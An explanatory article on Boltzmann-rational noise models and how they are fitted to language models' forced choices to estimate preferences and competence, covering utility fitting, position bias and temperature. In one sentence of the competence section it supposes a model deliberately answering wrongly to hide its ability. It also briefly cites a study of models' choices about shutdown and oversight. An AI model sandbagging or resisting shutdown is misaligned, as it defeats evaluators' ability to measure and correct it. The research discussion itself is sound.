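# Boltzmann-rational noise models of language model choices, and where they break

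## The Boltzmann choice rule and how it is used to infer goals from behaviour

Boltzmann rationality is a statistical model of how an agent chooses. It assigns each option a number, called its utility, and assumes that the agent tries to choose the option with the highest utility but sometimes makes errors. The more utility an error would lose, the less likely it is. A single adjustable parameter sets how error-prone the agent is. Psychologists and economists developed the model to study how people choose between tones, drinks or ways of getting to work, and researchers in robotics and machine learning later used it to infer what people want from what they do. More recently, researchers have begun to fit it to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They use it to estimate a language model's preferences from forced choices and its ability from its answers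 to benchmark questions.

At the core of the model is one formula. If option i has utility Uᵢ, the probability of choosing it is

P(i) = exp(βUᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(βUⱼ)

where the sum runs over everything on the menu. The same formula appears in statistical physics, hence the name Boltzmann; computer scientists call it softmax and economists call it the logit. The number β is the rationality parameter, for which some papers write α, λ or μ. Dividing the probability of one option by that of another and taking logarithms gives a form that is often easier to think with:

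log [P(i) / P(j)] = β(Uᵢ − Uⱼ)

So the log-odds between two options are just the gap in utility, multiplied by β.

At β = 0 every exponential equals 1, so each of n options has probability 1/n regardless of its value. As β grows without limit, the probability of the best option approaches 1. Bierlaire's *Derivation of the logit model* also shows that options tied for best share the probability equally in this limit. Between these extremes, the agent is less likely to choose an option the further its value falls below the best. With β = 2, an agent choosing between two options takes the better one 55% of the time if their values differ by 0.1 and 99.8% of the time if they differ by 3.

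Raising β makes an agent more rational by this measure, but it can also make the agent choose its second-best option more often. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, proves that an option's probability rises with β while its utility exceeds the average utility of all the options, weighted by their current choice probabilities, and falls once the average exceeds its utility. For example, if three options have utilities of 1, 0.8 and 0, the probability of choosing the middle one is 33% at β = 0, 37% at β = 2 and 12% at β = 10.

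### Where the formula comes from

The psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed in 1927 that each object a person compares calls up a momentary value, made of a fixed part and a random disturbance, and that the person picks whichever value is highest at that moment. Models with this structure are random utility models. Thurstone assumed that the disturbances follow the normal distribution, which for two options gives

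P(i over j) = Φ((Uᵢ − Uⱼ) / (σ√2))

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve and σ the standard deviation of each disturbance. R. Duncan Luce came at the problem from the other end in 1959, with a restriction on the choice probabilities themselves and no account of what goes on inside the chooser. Luce's axiom holds exactly when each option has a positive weight vᵢ and its probability on any menu is its weight divided by the sum of the weights on that menu. Write the weight as exp(βUᵢ) and this is the Boltzmann rule.

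The two theories are much closer than they look. Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, credits Holman and Marley with the link: a Thurstone chooser obeys Luce's rule if the disturbances follow the Gumbel distribution (Yellott calls it the double exponential), a lopsided bell with a longer tail on the right. The proof is short. Give each option an alarm clock that rings after a random, exponentially distributed time, at rate vᵢ, and choose the option whose clock rings first. The chance that clock i wins is

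∫ vᵢ exp(−vᵢt) · Πⱼ≠ᵢ exp(−vⱼt) dt = vᵢ / Σⱼ vⱼ

with t running from zero to infinity, since clock i must ring at t and all the others must still be silent. Now take minus the logarithm of each ringing time. The earliest ring becomes the highest number, and each number has the form βUᵢ plus a Gumbel disturbance. Dividing through by β gives utility plus noise with a standard deviation of about 1.28/β. That is the sense in which β measures noise: double it and the disturbances halve.

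McFadden (1972) brought the rule into economics in *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior*, and later recalled in ACCESS Magazine that he had built on the psychology of Thurstone, Marschak and Luce. McFadden and Yellott independently proved a converse of the Holman–Marley result, that if the disturbances are independent and identically distributed, only Gumbel noise yields Luce's rule. Both early proofs needed extra technical assumptions. By 1977, Yellott had shown that menus of two and three options are enough to establish the converse, while menus of two alone are not, because other distributions give exactly the same pairwise choice probabilities as the Gumbel.

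In practice, the normal and Gumbel versions are hard to tell apart using choices between pairs. Suppose someone picks A over B 75% of the time and B over C two times in three. Under the Boltzmann rule, they must pick A over C 85.7% of the time, compared with 86.5% under Thurstone's normal version. A few hundred choices are too few to detect that difference. In principle, choices from larger menus can distinguish the two, and Yellott found an appealing condition that only the Gumbel version satisfies. Suppose a person is offered a cup of coffee, a cup of tea and a glass of milk, and then k identical copies of each. If the chance of choosing coffee is the same for every k, and the disturbances are independent, they must be Gumbel.

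The Boltzmann rule can also be derived without assuming any noise. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) derives it from two conditions that an agent's choice probabilities should meet. Better actions must get higher probability, and the odds between two actions must depend only on the difference in their values. The second condition strengthens independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires the odds between two options to stay the same when other options are added or removed. Let ψ(d) be the odds in favour of an action that is better by d. With three actions, the odds of a over b times the odds of b over c must equal the odds of a over c, so ψ(d₁)ψ(d₂) = ψ(d₁ + d₂). The only increasing functions that satisfy this equation are exponentials, ψ(d) = exp(βd). With only two actions, this equation does not apply, and other rules also meet both conditions, including one based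 on the normal curve.

Pitis's full theorem also gives the value of having a menu to choose from, which is the average utility of the choice plus 1/β times its entropy, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are. For this result, the agent must also have expected-utility preferences over plans in which only the environment is random, be consistent over time, and choose each action with a probability that depends only on how much value the menu would lose without it. Pitis calls this last assumption strong. The theorem is prescriptive, describing how to design an agent, so it is not evidence that any existing system behaves this way. The choice rule also follows mostly from the condition on odds, so someone who doubts the Boltzmann rule for some agent will doubt that condition.

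### Inverse planning

Run forwards, the rule predicts choices from utilities. Most of its uses in artificial intelligence run it backwards. An observer who sees actions and wants to know the goal behind them can apply Bayes' rule:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

The Boltzmann rule gives the likelihood, the first factor on the right. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) gave the method its name in psychology.

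For example, a walker passes three junctions, and an observer wants to know whether she is heading for the station or the market. Both are equally likely beforehand. At each junction, left is better by 1 if she is going to the station, and right is better by 1 if she is going to the market. She goes left, left, right. With β = 1, she takes the better turning with probability 0.731 and the worse one with probability 0.269. If her goal is the station, the three moves have probability 0.731 × 0.731 × 0.269 = 0.144. If it is the market, they have probability 0.269 × 0.269 × 0.731 = 0.053. The probability that she is heading for the station is therefore 0.144/(0.144 + 0.053), or 73%.

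That 73% depends on β as well as on the walk. With β = 0.1, the same three moves give the station a probability of 52%, and with β = 3 they give it 95%. An observer who assumes the walker is a perfect maximiser cannot infer the goal, because neither goal allows all three moves and both likelihoods are therefore zero. The main practical reason to include noise in the model is that without it a single slip rules out the true goal.

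The observer could also estimate β from the walk. If the goal is the station throughout, the best-fitting value is log 2, about 0.69, at which the walker errs one time in three. If the observer also allows that she set out for the station but switched to the market before the third junction, then under that explanation she made no errors, and the likelihood keeps increasing with β. The observer must multiply this likelihood by the prior probability of such a switch, which makes the explanation less probable.

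Baker and colleagues found the same thing when they showed 16 people animations of a small circle moving through a maze on a grid of 17 by 9 squares, with three possible goals marked A, B and C. The animation paused partway and the viewer rated how likely each goal was. In their planning model, every step before the goal had a cost, so the utility of a move was minus the expected cost of reaching the goal after making it. They were testing whether viewers reason as if the circle were a Boltzmann-rational agent, so the estimated β describes the agent that viewers had in mind.

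On the same set of paths, a version of the model with one fixed goal per path correlated 0.82 with people's ratings, and a version in which goals could change correlated 0.97 with the same ratings. The best-fitting β was 0.5 in the fixed-goal version and 2.0 in the other. Some of the paths included detours, and with one fixed goal a detour can only be noise, so fitting those paths required a lower β.

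In a second experiment, 16 new participants watched whole paths and then judged what the goal had been at an earlier point. The version of the model with changing goals still correlated 0.95 with their ratings, but its best-fitting β fell to 0.5. Baker and colleagues suggest that participants may have expected noisier agents because the instructions said scientists were unsure how the creatures decide where to go, or that the task was harder and participants were less sure of their judgments. Either way, a fitted β absorbs the effects of whatever the rest of the model leaves out, including goals the modeller did not list and uncertainty in whoever supplied the data. We can treat it as a measure of the agent's rationality only if we are confident that the rest of the model is right.

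Later work has extended the method beyond mazes. *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind* lists beliefs, preferences, costs, habits and intelligence among the things that inverse planning models infer from behaviour, with inferences that closely match those of human observers.

### What choices alone cannot settle

Take two options with utilities 1 and 0 and an agent with β = 2. The agent picks the better option with probability e²/(e² + 1), which is 0.88. Now take utilities 2 and 0 and β = 1. The probability is again e²/(e² + 1). No quantity of choices will separate a careful agent with mild preferences from a sloppy one with strong preferences, because utility and β enter the formula only as a product. (Adding the same constant to every utility changes nothing either, since it cancels between the top and bottom of the fraction.)

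Researchers therefore fix either the noise parameter or the scale of the utilities by convention. Economists usually set the noise parameter to 1 and leave the scale of the utilities free, as Bierlaire describes. Helzner instead fixes the utility scale, setting the worst consequence at 0 and the best at 1, which gives the noise parameter a definite unit. Helzner then compares values of the parameter only within one experimental design, where the range of consequences stays the same. Pitis calls any claim about the right temperature "vacuous without fixing the reward scale". For example, a report that one system has β = 2 and another β = 1 can't be interpreted unless it also gives the units of utility.

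A more basic limit is that a good fit to choices from one set of options doesn't support the Boltzmann rule, because some set of utilities will always fit them. Suppose an agent picks among three options with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. If β = 1 and each utility is the logarithm of the corresponding probability (−0.36, −1.61 and −2.30), the rule returns exactly those probabilities. For any other positive β, dividing the logarithms by β gives the same result. This method works for any nonzero probabilities, whether they come from a coin, a roulette wheel or a chess master.

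The Boltzmann rule makes testable claims because the same utilities must account for choices from every menu. Three options offered in every combination give five free probabilities, one for each of the three pairs and two for the full menu, and the rule must fit all five with two utility differences. Ten options offered in pairs give 45 probabilities and only nine differences. In the earlier example, A was chosen over B 75% of the time and B over C two-thirds of the time, which fixed the predicted probability of choosing A over C. If the agent in fact picked A over C only 60% of the time, no utilities or value of β could fit all three results. Similarly, using a single β to describe a system across a whole benchmark makes a stronger claim than using a separate β for each question.

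### Logits, temperature and two meanings of utility

Language models add a complication, because they contain the Boltzmann formula already. A language model reads the text so far and computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, a token being a word or a piece of one. The software around the model turns the logits z into probabilities,

P(token i) = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

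draws a token at random with those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. T is the sampling temperature, a setting that the user or the developer picks. With logits of 2, 1 and 0, the top token has probability 67% at T = 1, 87% at T = 0.5 and 51% at T = 2. At T = 0 the division has no meaning, and the software simply takes the highest-scoring token each time, which is greedy decoding. (Statisticians also use "logit" for the log-odds of a probability.)

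This is the choice rule from the start of the section, with logits in place of utilities and 1/T in place of β. Any set of nonzero token probabilities can be written in this form, for the same reason that the roulette wheel's can, so the match does not make language models Boltzmann-rational by construction and gives no evidence about whether they pursue goals. Helzner therefore distinguishes the sampling temperature from the reciprocal of the fitted rationality parameter, and treats how one changes with the other as an experimental question. A more substantive claim would be that T acts as the noise on whole answers, which would require halving T to double the log-odds between any two final answers.

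Researchers use the word "utility" in two ways when they apply it to a language model. Sometimes it means what the model prefers. Researchers repeatedly ask the model which of two outcomes it would rather bring about, across many pairs, and look for utilities that account for its answers. Nobody knows the utilities beforehand, and the only check is whether the choices are consistent with each other.

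Other work uses utility to represent competence, meaning how strongly the system favours the correct answer. This has a precedent in economics. In *Discrete Choice Methods with Simulation*, Train counts a student answering a multiple-choice test as making a discrete choice, like a customer choosing a product. The simplest version gives the correct option utility 1 and each wrong option utility 0. On a question with four options, the probability of a correct answer is then e^β/(e^β + 3), so 25% accuracy means β = 0, 71% means β = 2 and 90% means β = 3.3. Because the answer key fixes the utilities, it settles the scale problem, and β can be used as a score for ability.

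These two readings can lead to completely different conclusions about the same data. For example, a system asked the same four-option question 100 times might give one wrong answer 95 times and the right answer 5 times. Fitting utilities to its choices would show a strong, steady preference for the wrong answer, with very little noise. If we instead scored the choices against the answer key, the best-fitting β would be below zero, or β = 0 (random guessing) if the model doesn't allow negative values.

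## Fitting a utility and a noise level to a model's choices

To estimate what a language model prefers, researchers make it choose between pairs of outcomes thousands of times, then look for one set of utilities that accounts for the choices. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin et al., 2025) did this with 500 outcomes and 23 models. Most later work copies its procedure, disputes its conclusions, or both.

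### Collecting the choices

Each outcome is a short statement about the world. Mazeika and colleagues used statements such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", and one in which an asteroid devastates the Earth. They label two statements A and B, ask the model which implied state of the world it would prefer, and tell it to reply with only the letter. Because they ask about implied states, the answer can depend on more than what the statement names. For example, a statement that a lifeboat has rescued forty sailors implies that a ship has sunk, so a utility fitted to that statement covers both events.

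Language models often favour an option because of its position, so the procedure presents each pair in both orders. Mazeika and colleagues sampled ten answers in each order and pooled the twenty. If a model picks the kayak nine times out of ten when it is option A and five times out of ten when it is option B, the estimated probability is 70%. A model that always answers A gets an estimate of 50%, the same as a model that is indifferent between the two options.

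Mazeika and colleagues argue that a model whose choice depends on the order of the options is usually indifferent between them. Given a choice between $3,000 and a car, GPT-4o answered A in both orders. It chose the money in both orders when they raised the sum to $10,000, and the car in both orders when they cut it to $1,000. Pooling the orders also made the fitted utilities markedly better at predicting new choices. However, it treats a fixed tendency to answer A as noise. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) instead randomises the order and includes a separate term for position, so that the fit estimates this tendency directly.

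If the true probability is 70%, an estimate from twenty samples has a standard error of about ten percentage points. Researchers who can see the model's token probabilities can avoid this error. If the model gives A a probability of 0.63 and B 0.27, with the rest going to other tokens, its probability of choosing A is 0.63/0.90, or 70%. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) uses this method for 12,500 comparisons among 500 concepts. The method doesn't directly apply to a model that reasons before it answers, because the probability of each letter then depends on the text the model has just written.

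Five hundred outcomes form 124,750 pairs, and asking about each pair twenty times would take about 2.5 million questions. In the conference version of their paper, Mazeika and colleagues give a default budget of 2N log₂N pairs for N outcomes, which is about 9,000 pairs for 500 outcomes. They start with a random set of pairs in which every outcome appears equally often, and fit the utilities. They then ask about pairs whose fitted utilities are close and whose outcomes have had few comparisons, refit, and repeat.

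### From percentages to utilities

Mazeika and colleagues fit a version of Thurstone's model in which each outcome has its own mean μ and its own variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ is again the cumulative normal curve. An outcome with a large variance pulls all of its comparisons towards 50%. If x is better than y by 1 and both have σ = 1, the model should choose x 76% of the time. If σ for one of them is 3, that falls to 62%. So this fit has no single noise level corresponding to β. A version with the same σ for every outcome does, and *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* uses that version.

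To fit the numbers, suppose the model chose x over y in k of n trials. The log-likelihood is

Σ [k log P(x over y) + (n − k) log(1 − P(x over y))]

summed over the pairs in the data, and an optimiser adjusts the means and variances to make it as large as possible. As with the Boltzmann rule, choices settle neither the zero point nor the scale, so the researcher fixes both by convention, for example by setting one outcome's utility to 0 and every σ to 1.

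In an invented example with that convention and twenty answers per pair, the model chooses a kayak over a horse 70% of the time, the horse over $10 80% of the time, and the kayak over $10 85% of the time. With σ = 1, each percentage p, taken alone, implies a utility gap of √2 × Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

| Pair | Observed | Gap implied by this pair alone | Fitted gap | Fitted probability |
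|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kayak over horse | 70% | 0.74 | 0.61 | 67% |
| Horse over $10 | 80% | 1.19 | 1.04 | 77% |
| Kayak over $10 | 85% | 1.47 | 1.65 | 88% |

The first two gaps add up to 1.93, but the direct comparison of kayak and $10 implies only 1.47, so no utilities match all three percentages. With $10 set at 0, the maximum likelihood estimates are 1.04 for the horse and 1.65 for the kayak. These miss each percentage by about three points, well within sampling error.

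Because the convention fixes the noise level, a model that chooses more consistently gets fitted utilities that are further apart. If the model had chosen the kayak over the horse and over $10 in all twenty trials, the likelihood would keep rising as the kayak's utility increased, so no finite value would maximise it. Wang and colleagues, who use the Bradley–Terry model (the Boltzmann rule applied to pairs), deal with this by penalising large utilities.

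The last step is to test the utilities on pairs held out of the fit. The fitted model predicts that the outcome with the higher mean utility will win, and its accuracy is the share of held-out pairs where this prediction matches the majority choice.

### What Utility Engineering found

The models were 18 open-weight and five proprietary systems, all from 2024 or earlier. They ranged from small members of the Llama and Qwen families to Llama 3.1 405B, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Grok-2. Mazeika and colleagues found a correlation of 0.756 between held-out accuracy and score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

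Utilities fitted to GPT-4o's choices predicted 92.0% of held-out choices. Mazeika and colleagues also fitted utilities to a simulated chooser that picks A or B at random. Those predicted 50.3%, which shows that the procedure does not find a ranking in pure noise.

They tested transitivity by drawing random triples of outcomes and checking each for a cycle, in which the model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. Cycles became rarer as models got larger, and fell below 1% of triples in the largest models.

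The paper measures completeness, which means having a preference or a settled indifference about every pair, by average confidence. This is the share of answers that go to the more popular option, averaged over pairs. It was 90.3% for GPT-4o and 58.7% for the random chooser, which scores above 50% because twenty coin tosses rarely split ten and ten. Confidence also rose with scale, but it is a poor proxy for completeness. An agent that is indifferent between all outcomes has complete preferences by the paper's definition, yet would score close to the random chooser.

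Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems "emerge in LLMs in a meaningful sense" and that models increasingly use them to make decisions. As further evidence, they trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to predict each outcome's mean and variance. The probes did little better than chance on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and nearly matched the ordinary fit on much larger models. They also asked models open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire. The largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

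The finding that drew most attention was about human lives. For each country, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve U(N) = a ln N + b to the utility of saving N people, and calculated how many lives in one country the model treats as equal to one in another. GPT-4o treated about ten American lives as equal to one Japanese life. If two countries share the same a, this exchange rate is exp(Δb/a), where Δb is the difference between their values of b. A model that hardly responds to the number of people saved has a small a, so even a slight preference for one country can produce a very large exchange rate.

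The lean may also depend on the lack of a third option. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) reports that when GPT-4o compared the same countries on a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint, it chose "No preference" every time. On a four-point scale with no midpoint, a ranking of countries reappeared. That ranking is a real regularity in GPT-4o's forced choices, but it is a bad guide to what GPT-4o would do when it can decline to favour anyone.

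### Replications and disputes

Later studies confirmed that a fitted ranking predicts most of a model's forced choices. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) repeated the procedure on seven newer models, with separate fits for religions, animals, countries and policies. Held-out accuracy averaged 94.4% and was never below 88.9%. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (Autenrieth, 2026) skipped the adaptive sampling and asked GPT-5.1 about all 10,296 pairs of 144 teaching scenarios, ten times each. The choices were 99.78% transitive, and the fitted utilities matched 92.79% of them. Some of those pairs were probably easy, since Autenrieth wrote the scenarios in sets of three: one that follows a teaching principle, one that is neutral and one that violates the principle.

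The evidence that coherence grows with capability is weaker. Wang and colleagues base this claim on 20 models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had to carry out the tasks they chose. When choosing which of two questions to answer, more capable models produced fewer cycles, with a correlation of −0.67, or −0.60 after the researchers dropped the six models with the strongest position bias. For workplace tasks, a similar exclusion left a correlation of only −0.25, which is indistinguishable from zero with 13 models. They prefer the unfiltered results because they consider cyclic choices incoherent whatever causes them. That is fair as a description of behaviour, but if weak models cycle mainly because they keep choosing the same answer letter, the trend is poor evidence that values become better organised with scale.

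Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, reject the claim. They took outcomes from the original list, wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable, and kept 100 of these sets after checks. They then had models choose between every version and 30 fixed statements, twenty times each. A coherent model should choose a more desirable version at least as often as a less desirable one. Averaged over 16 model configurations, only 59.5% of the seven-step curves showed no drop in how often the model chose the outcome as it became more desirable.

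A statistical model that used the step on the ladder still predicted held-out choices well. Given one case where the language model chose the ladder statement and one where it didn't, the statistical model gave the first a higher probability of that choice 91.8% of the time, compared with 66.4% when Ajayi and colleagues shuffled the steps. So a utility function can predict choices well overall and still get many fine comparisons wrong.

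Larger models did not consistently do better. With reasoning turned off, 25.3% of the curves for the smallest version of GPT-5.4 never dipped, compared with 54.1% for the middle version and 41.3% for the largest. Turning reasoning on raised these to 58.2%, 74.3% and 58.6%.

A curve that slips from 50% to 48% fails this test, although a random utility model allows small dips in a finite sample. The test also can't detect a model whose choices don't respond to the improvements, because a flat curve passes. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 80.1%, and its average curves were notably flat. The percentages are therefore an imperfect measure of coherence, but the results within the GPT-5.4 family still count against a simple rule that bigger models are more coherent.

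*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) rejects the assumption that preference cycles are only noise around a single ranking. In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) gave eight models trade-offs involving shutdown, deletion and oversight, and found meaningful coherence in only 5 of 48 combinations of model and topic. Evidently, a good fit across a broad list of outcomes doesn't guarantee a good fit on the topics that matter most for safety.

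### What a good fit shows

A good fit means that a short list of numbers summarises a large number of choices, and anyone with the list can predict how the model will choose between pairs that nobody has tried. But a good fit is not enough to show that the model has values. A program that always picks whichever statement comes first in alphabetical order has perfect confidence, no cycles, and held-out accuracy close to 100%, yet it has no values. Ajayi and colleagues draw on a similar point from philosophy, that it is easy to represent choices with a utility function.

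Held-out accuracy also provides almost no evidence about the noise. It measures only whether the fit predicts which option the model chooses more often, so a fit that predicts 55% where the model chooses 95% still counts as correct for that pair. Replacing the normal curve with the Boltzmann rule, or with any other rule that favours the option with higher utility, would not change the score if the ranking stayed the same. Testing a particular noise model requires comparing predicted and observed percentages.

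Even matching percentages would not show that noise of this kind exists inside the model. In Thurstone's account, the chooser draws a fresh value for each outcome at every comparison. A language model that answers with a single letter instead computes the same probabilities for A and B each time it runs on a given prompt, apart from small numerical differences, and the software then draws one of the letters. The 70% is computed before the random draw, so the model need not add noise to the value of a kayak to produce it.

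The probes come closer to evidence about mechanism because they use the model's activations. They show that larger models contain information about the fitted utilities, but not that the models use it to choose. A probe could be detecting something that only correlates with preference, such as how pleasant a statement sounds. To test whether the models use this information, researchers would need to change the relevant activations and see whether the choices change to match.

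Zhou and Ackerman tested whether fitted preferences affect anything besides the answers to forced choices. They asked models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition, and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the entry won. In one version the model ranked that outcome high, and in the other it ranked it low. Language-model judges that could not see the promised outcome preferred the work done for the high-ranked one 51.2% of the time (95% interval 48.7% to 53.6%). Simply urging the models to try hard produced the better entry 76.8% of the time, which shows that the models had room to improve and that the judges could detect extra effort.

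So the outcomes a model picks in forced choices do not seem to work as rewards for it, at least in writing tasks. But *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that how persistently models work at a task that earns a donation depends on who receives the money. Whether fitted utilities predict behaviour probably has to be checked separately for each kind of behaviour.

### Using the same fit to measure competence

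When a question has a correct answer, the answer key supplies the utilities, 1 for the correct option and 0 for each wrong one, and researchers fit only β. Suppose a model answers K of N four-option questions correctly. The likelihood is highest when the predicted accuracy equals K/N, which gives

β = log [3K / (N − K)]

For 750 correct answers out of 1,000, β is log 9, or 2.20. With m options per question, m − 1 replaces the 3.

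On a test where every question has the same number of options, β is just accuracy on a different scale. But if the number of options varies, a single β also predicts how accuracy changes with it. For example, a model with β = 2.20 should get 90% on two-option questions and 50% on ten-option questions. If it gets 90% on the two-option questions but 70% on the ten-option ones, a single β cannot describe it.

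The Boltzmann rule also predicts that a model's mistakes will cluster on wrong options that earn partial credit. If one wrong option on a four-option question is worth 0.5, the same β implies that the model will pick the correct answer 64% of the time, the half-right answer 21%, and each of the others 7%. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) combines the Boltzmann rule with a fixed share of random answers to allow for choices that ignore the options altogether.

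To read β as skill, we also have to assume that the model is trying to answer correctly. A model that knows every answer and deliberately gets a quarter of them wrong has the same β as one that knows less and does its best.

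## Why sampling temperature is not a rationality parameter

The last step of a language model and the Boltzmann rule share one formula, with 1/T in the place of β. That makes it tempting to treat temperature as a dial for rationality, and some researchers have used it as one. But the dial works that way only if the logits measure utility and nothing else. The easiest case to check is a choice that the model makes in a single token, such as replying A or B with no text beforehand, because the odds then depend on just two logits and T. (Temperature has more complicated effects on long answers, which the next section takes up.)

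### When the logits do measure utility

For a one-token choice between A and B,

log [P(A) / P(B)] = (z_A − z_B) / T

Suppose each logit is exactly k times the utility of its option, plus a constant shared by both options. The constant cancels, so the log-odds are k(U_A − U_B)/T and β = k/T. In this ideal case, halving the temperature doubles β.

Even here, β depends on k as well as T. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) derives the same relation and estimates k for twelve models, all at T = 1. The models chose between investment portfolios with stated expected returns and standard deviations, and the fitted utility rose with return and fell with risk. A one-unit difference in utility, equivalent to roughly one percentage point of expected return, changed the log-odds by 1.48 for Gemma 4 31B and by 0.04 for Llama 3.1 8B. Gemma's β was therefore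 almost forty times Llama's, although both models had the same settings. Llama would need a temperature of about 0.026 to match Gemma's β at T = 1.

The analogy also fails at high temperatures. At β = 0, the Boltzmann rule picks each option on the menu with equal probability. A very high T instead spreads the probability over the model's whole vocabulary, so most replies are not options. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, asked three open-weight models for one-letter answers at a range of temperatures. Gemma 4 31B gave a valid letter 99.8% of the time at T = 1.5 but 87% at T = 2. For Qwen3.8 27B, the share fell from 97% at T = 1.25 to 85% at T = 1.5.

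### What a fixed bias does

Real logits contain more than utility. Write z = kU + b, where b is a bonus that an option gets for its position in the list, its label or its wording. The log-odds are now

log [P(A) / P(B)] = [k(U_A − U_B) + (b_A − b_B)] / T

Temperature divides the bias as well as the utility. Lowering the temperature magnifies both by the same factor, so the model chooses the option with the higher logit more often, even when that option is not the better one.

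For example, let k = 1, let one option be better than the other by 1, and suppose that being listed first adds 1.5 logits to an option. When the better option is listed second, the log-odds of choosing it are (1 − 1.5)/T. When it is listed first, they are (1 + 1.5)/T. The table gives the probability of choosing the better option.

| T | Better option second | Better option first | Average of the two | β fitted to the average | k/T |
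|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.99 | 0.63 | 0.54 | 2 |
| 0.1 | under 0.01 | over 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 10 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 | infinite |

When the better option is listed second, the model chooses it less and less often as the temperature falls. A researcher who used only that order would conclude that the model prefers the worse option, and prefers it more strongly at lower temperatures.

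If the researcher pools both orders, the better option gets 65% of the choices at T = 1 and 50% at T = 0, so the fitted β falls to zero as T does, while k/T goes to infinity. At T = 0 the model picks the first option every time, but its fitted β is the same as that of a model that is indifferent between the options and chooses at random.

This happens only when the bias outweighs the difference in utility. If the better option were better by 2, it would have the higher logit in both orders, and a model at T = 0 would always choose it. Across many pairs, the pooled share of choices for the better option at T = 0 is therefore a step, at 50% for pairs whose utilities differ by less than 1.5 and 100% for pairs that differ by more. No value of β produces this step, and the value that fits best depends on how many close pairs the researcher included.

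GPT-4o's choices between a car and a sum of money, from the previous section, have this form. Mazeika and colleagues took the model to be indifferent when it answered A in both orders, but this pattern shows only that the difference in utility was smaller than the bias. In the example above, a model could favour one option by 1.4 logits, enough to choose it 80% of the time at T = 1 without the bias, and still look indifferent at T = 0.

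If the model's token probabilities are available, a simple repair is to average the log-odds of the two orders instead of the probabilities. In the example, −0.5/T and 2.5/T average to 1/T, the right answer at every temperature above zero. The *AnyJev Technical Report* (2026) extends this to longer menus by rotating the options until each has occupied every position. It shows that if position simply adds to the logit, averaging the logarithms removes the bias exactly, while averaging the probabilities does not.

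The repair is much harder with sampled answers. At T = 0.1, the model in the example picks the better option less than once in 100 tries when that option comes second. Twenty samples would probably contain no such choice, which would make the estimated log-odds infinite.

Swapping the order of the options also doesn't remove biases caused by how they are described. If a model favours an outcome because its description is longer or more cheerful, that bias is present in both orders, and any fitted utility will include it.

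Other researchers estimate the bias together with the other parameters, as Wang and colleagues did. *Every Wrong Answer Counts* (2026) describes how language models choose among the options on multiple-choice benchmarks, using one sharpness parameter for each model and separate parameters for its preference for each position. The sharpness parameter corresponds to β. Because position has its own parameters, a model can be both sharp and badly biased.

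### How large the biases are

Buchanan and Foster measured the bias by offering each model a choice between two identical portfolios. A model with no bias would give each label half the probability. In nine of the twelve models, the favoured label got more than 95% on average. For Qwen 3 14B it got about 99.95%, which corresponds to a gap of 7.6 between the two logits.

If the first position were worth that much in every pair, it would outweigh a difference of about 12 percentage points in expected return, and position would decide most of Qwen's choices. But Buchanan and Foster report that the bias matters only when the portfolios are identical or nearly so. They consider it harmless for identical ones, because the investor ends up with the same portfolio either way. The position bonus therefore probably shrinks as the options become more different, so a constant b is a simplification.

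In other tasks, position overrides a real difference between the options. Foster used a version of matching pennies, a game in which two players move at the same time and one wants the moves to match while the other wants them to differ. The matching player picks Top or Bottom, and one of the prizes for Top is a multiple of a base prize, here $100. If the opponent is equally likely to make either move, Bottom is worth $150 on average, and Top is worth $150 when the multiple is 2, $250 when it is 4 and $450 when it is 8.

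| Multiple | Top chosen when listed first | Top chosen when listed second | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| 4 | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| 8 | 100% | 85% | 92% |

These are one-letter answers from Gemma 4 31B at T = 1, and they closely follow the step described above. An opponent could predict the model's move on any given prompt with certainty. Someone who saw only the pooled column would conclude that an extra $100 makes no difference to the model and an extra $300 makes a large one. They might also think the model was playing the equilibrium strategy, because its pooled share of Top matches the equilibrium share at multiples of 2 and 4. In equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy, the matching player chooses Top exactly half the time whatever the multiple.

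The letter that labels an action also affects how often a model chooses it. In the same one-letter answers, Qwen3.8 27B chose an action 29 percentage points less often when it was labeled J than when it was labeled F. Nemotron 3.5 Lightning chose an action 48 points more often as Z than as W. A researcher who swaps the order of the options but keeps each option's letter would miss these effects, so Foster varied letters and order separately.

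### Fitted noise at different temperatures

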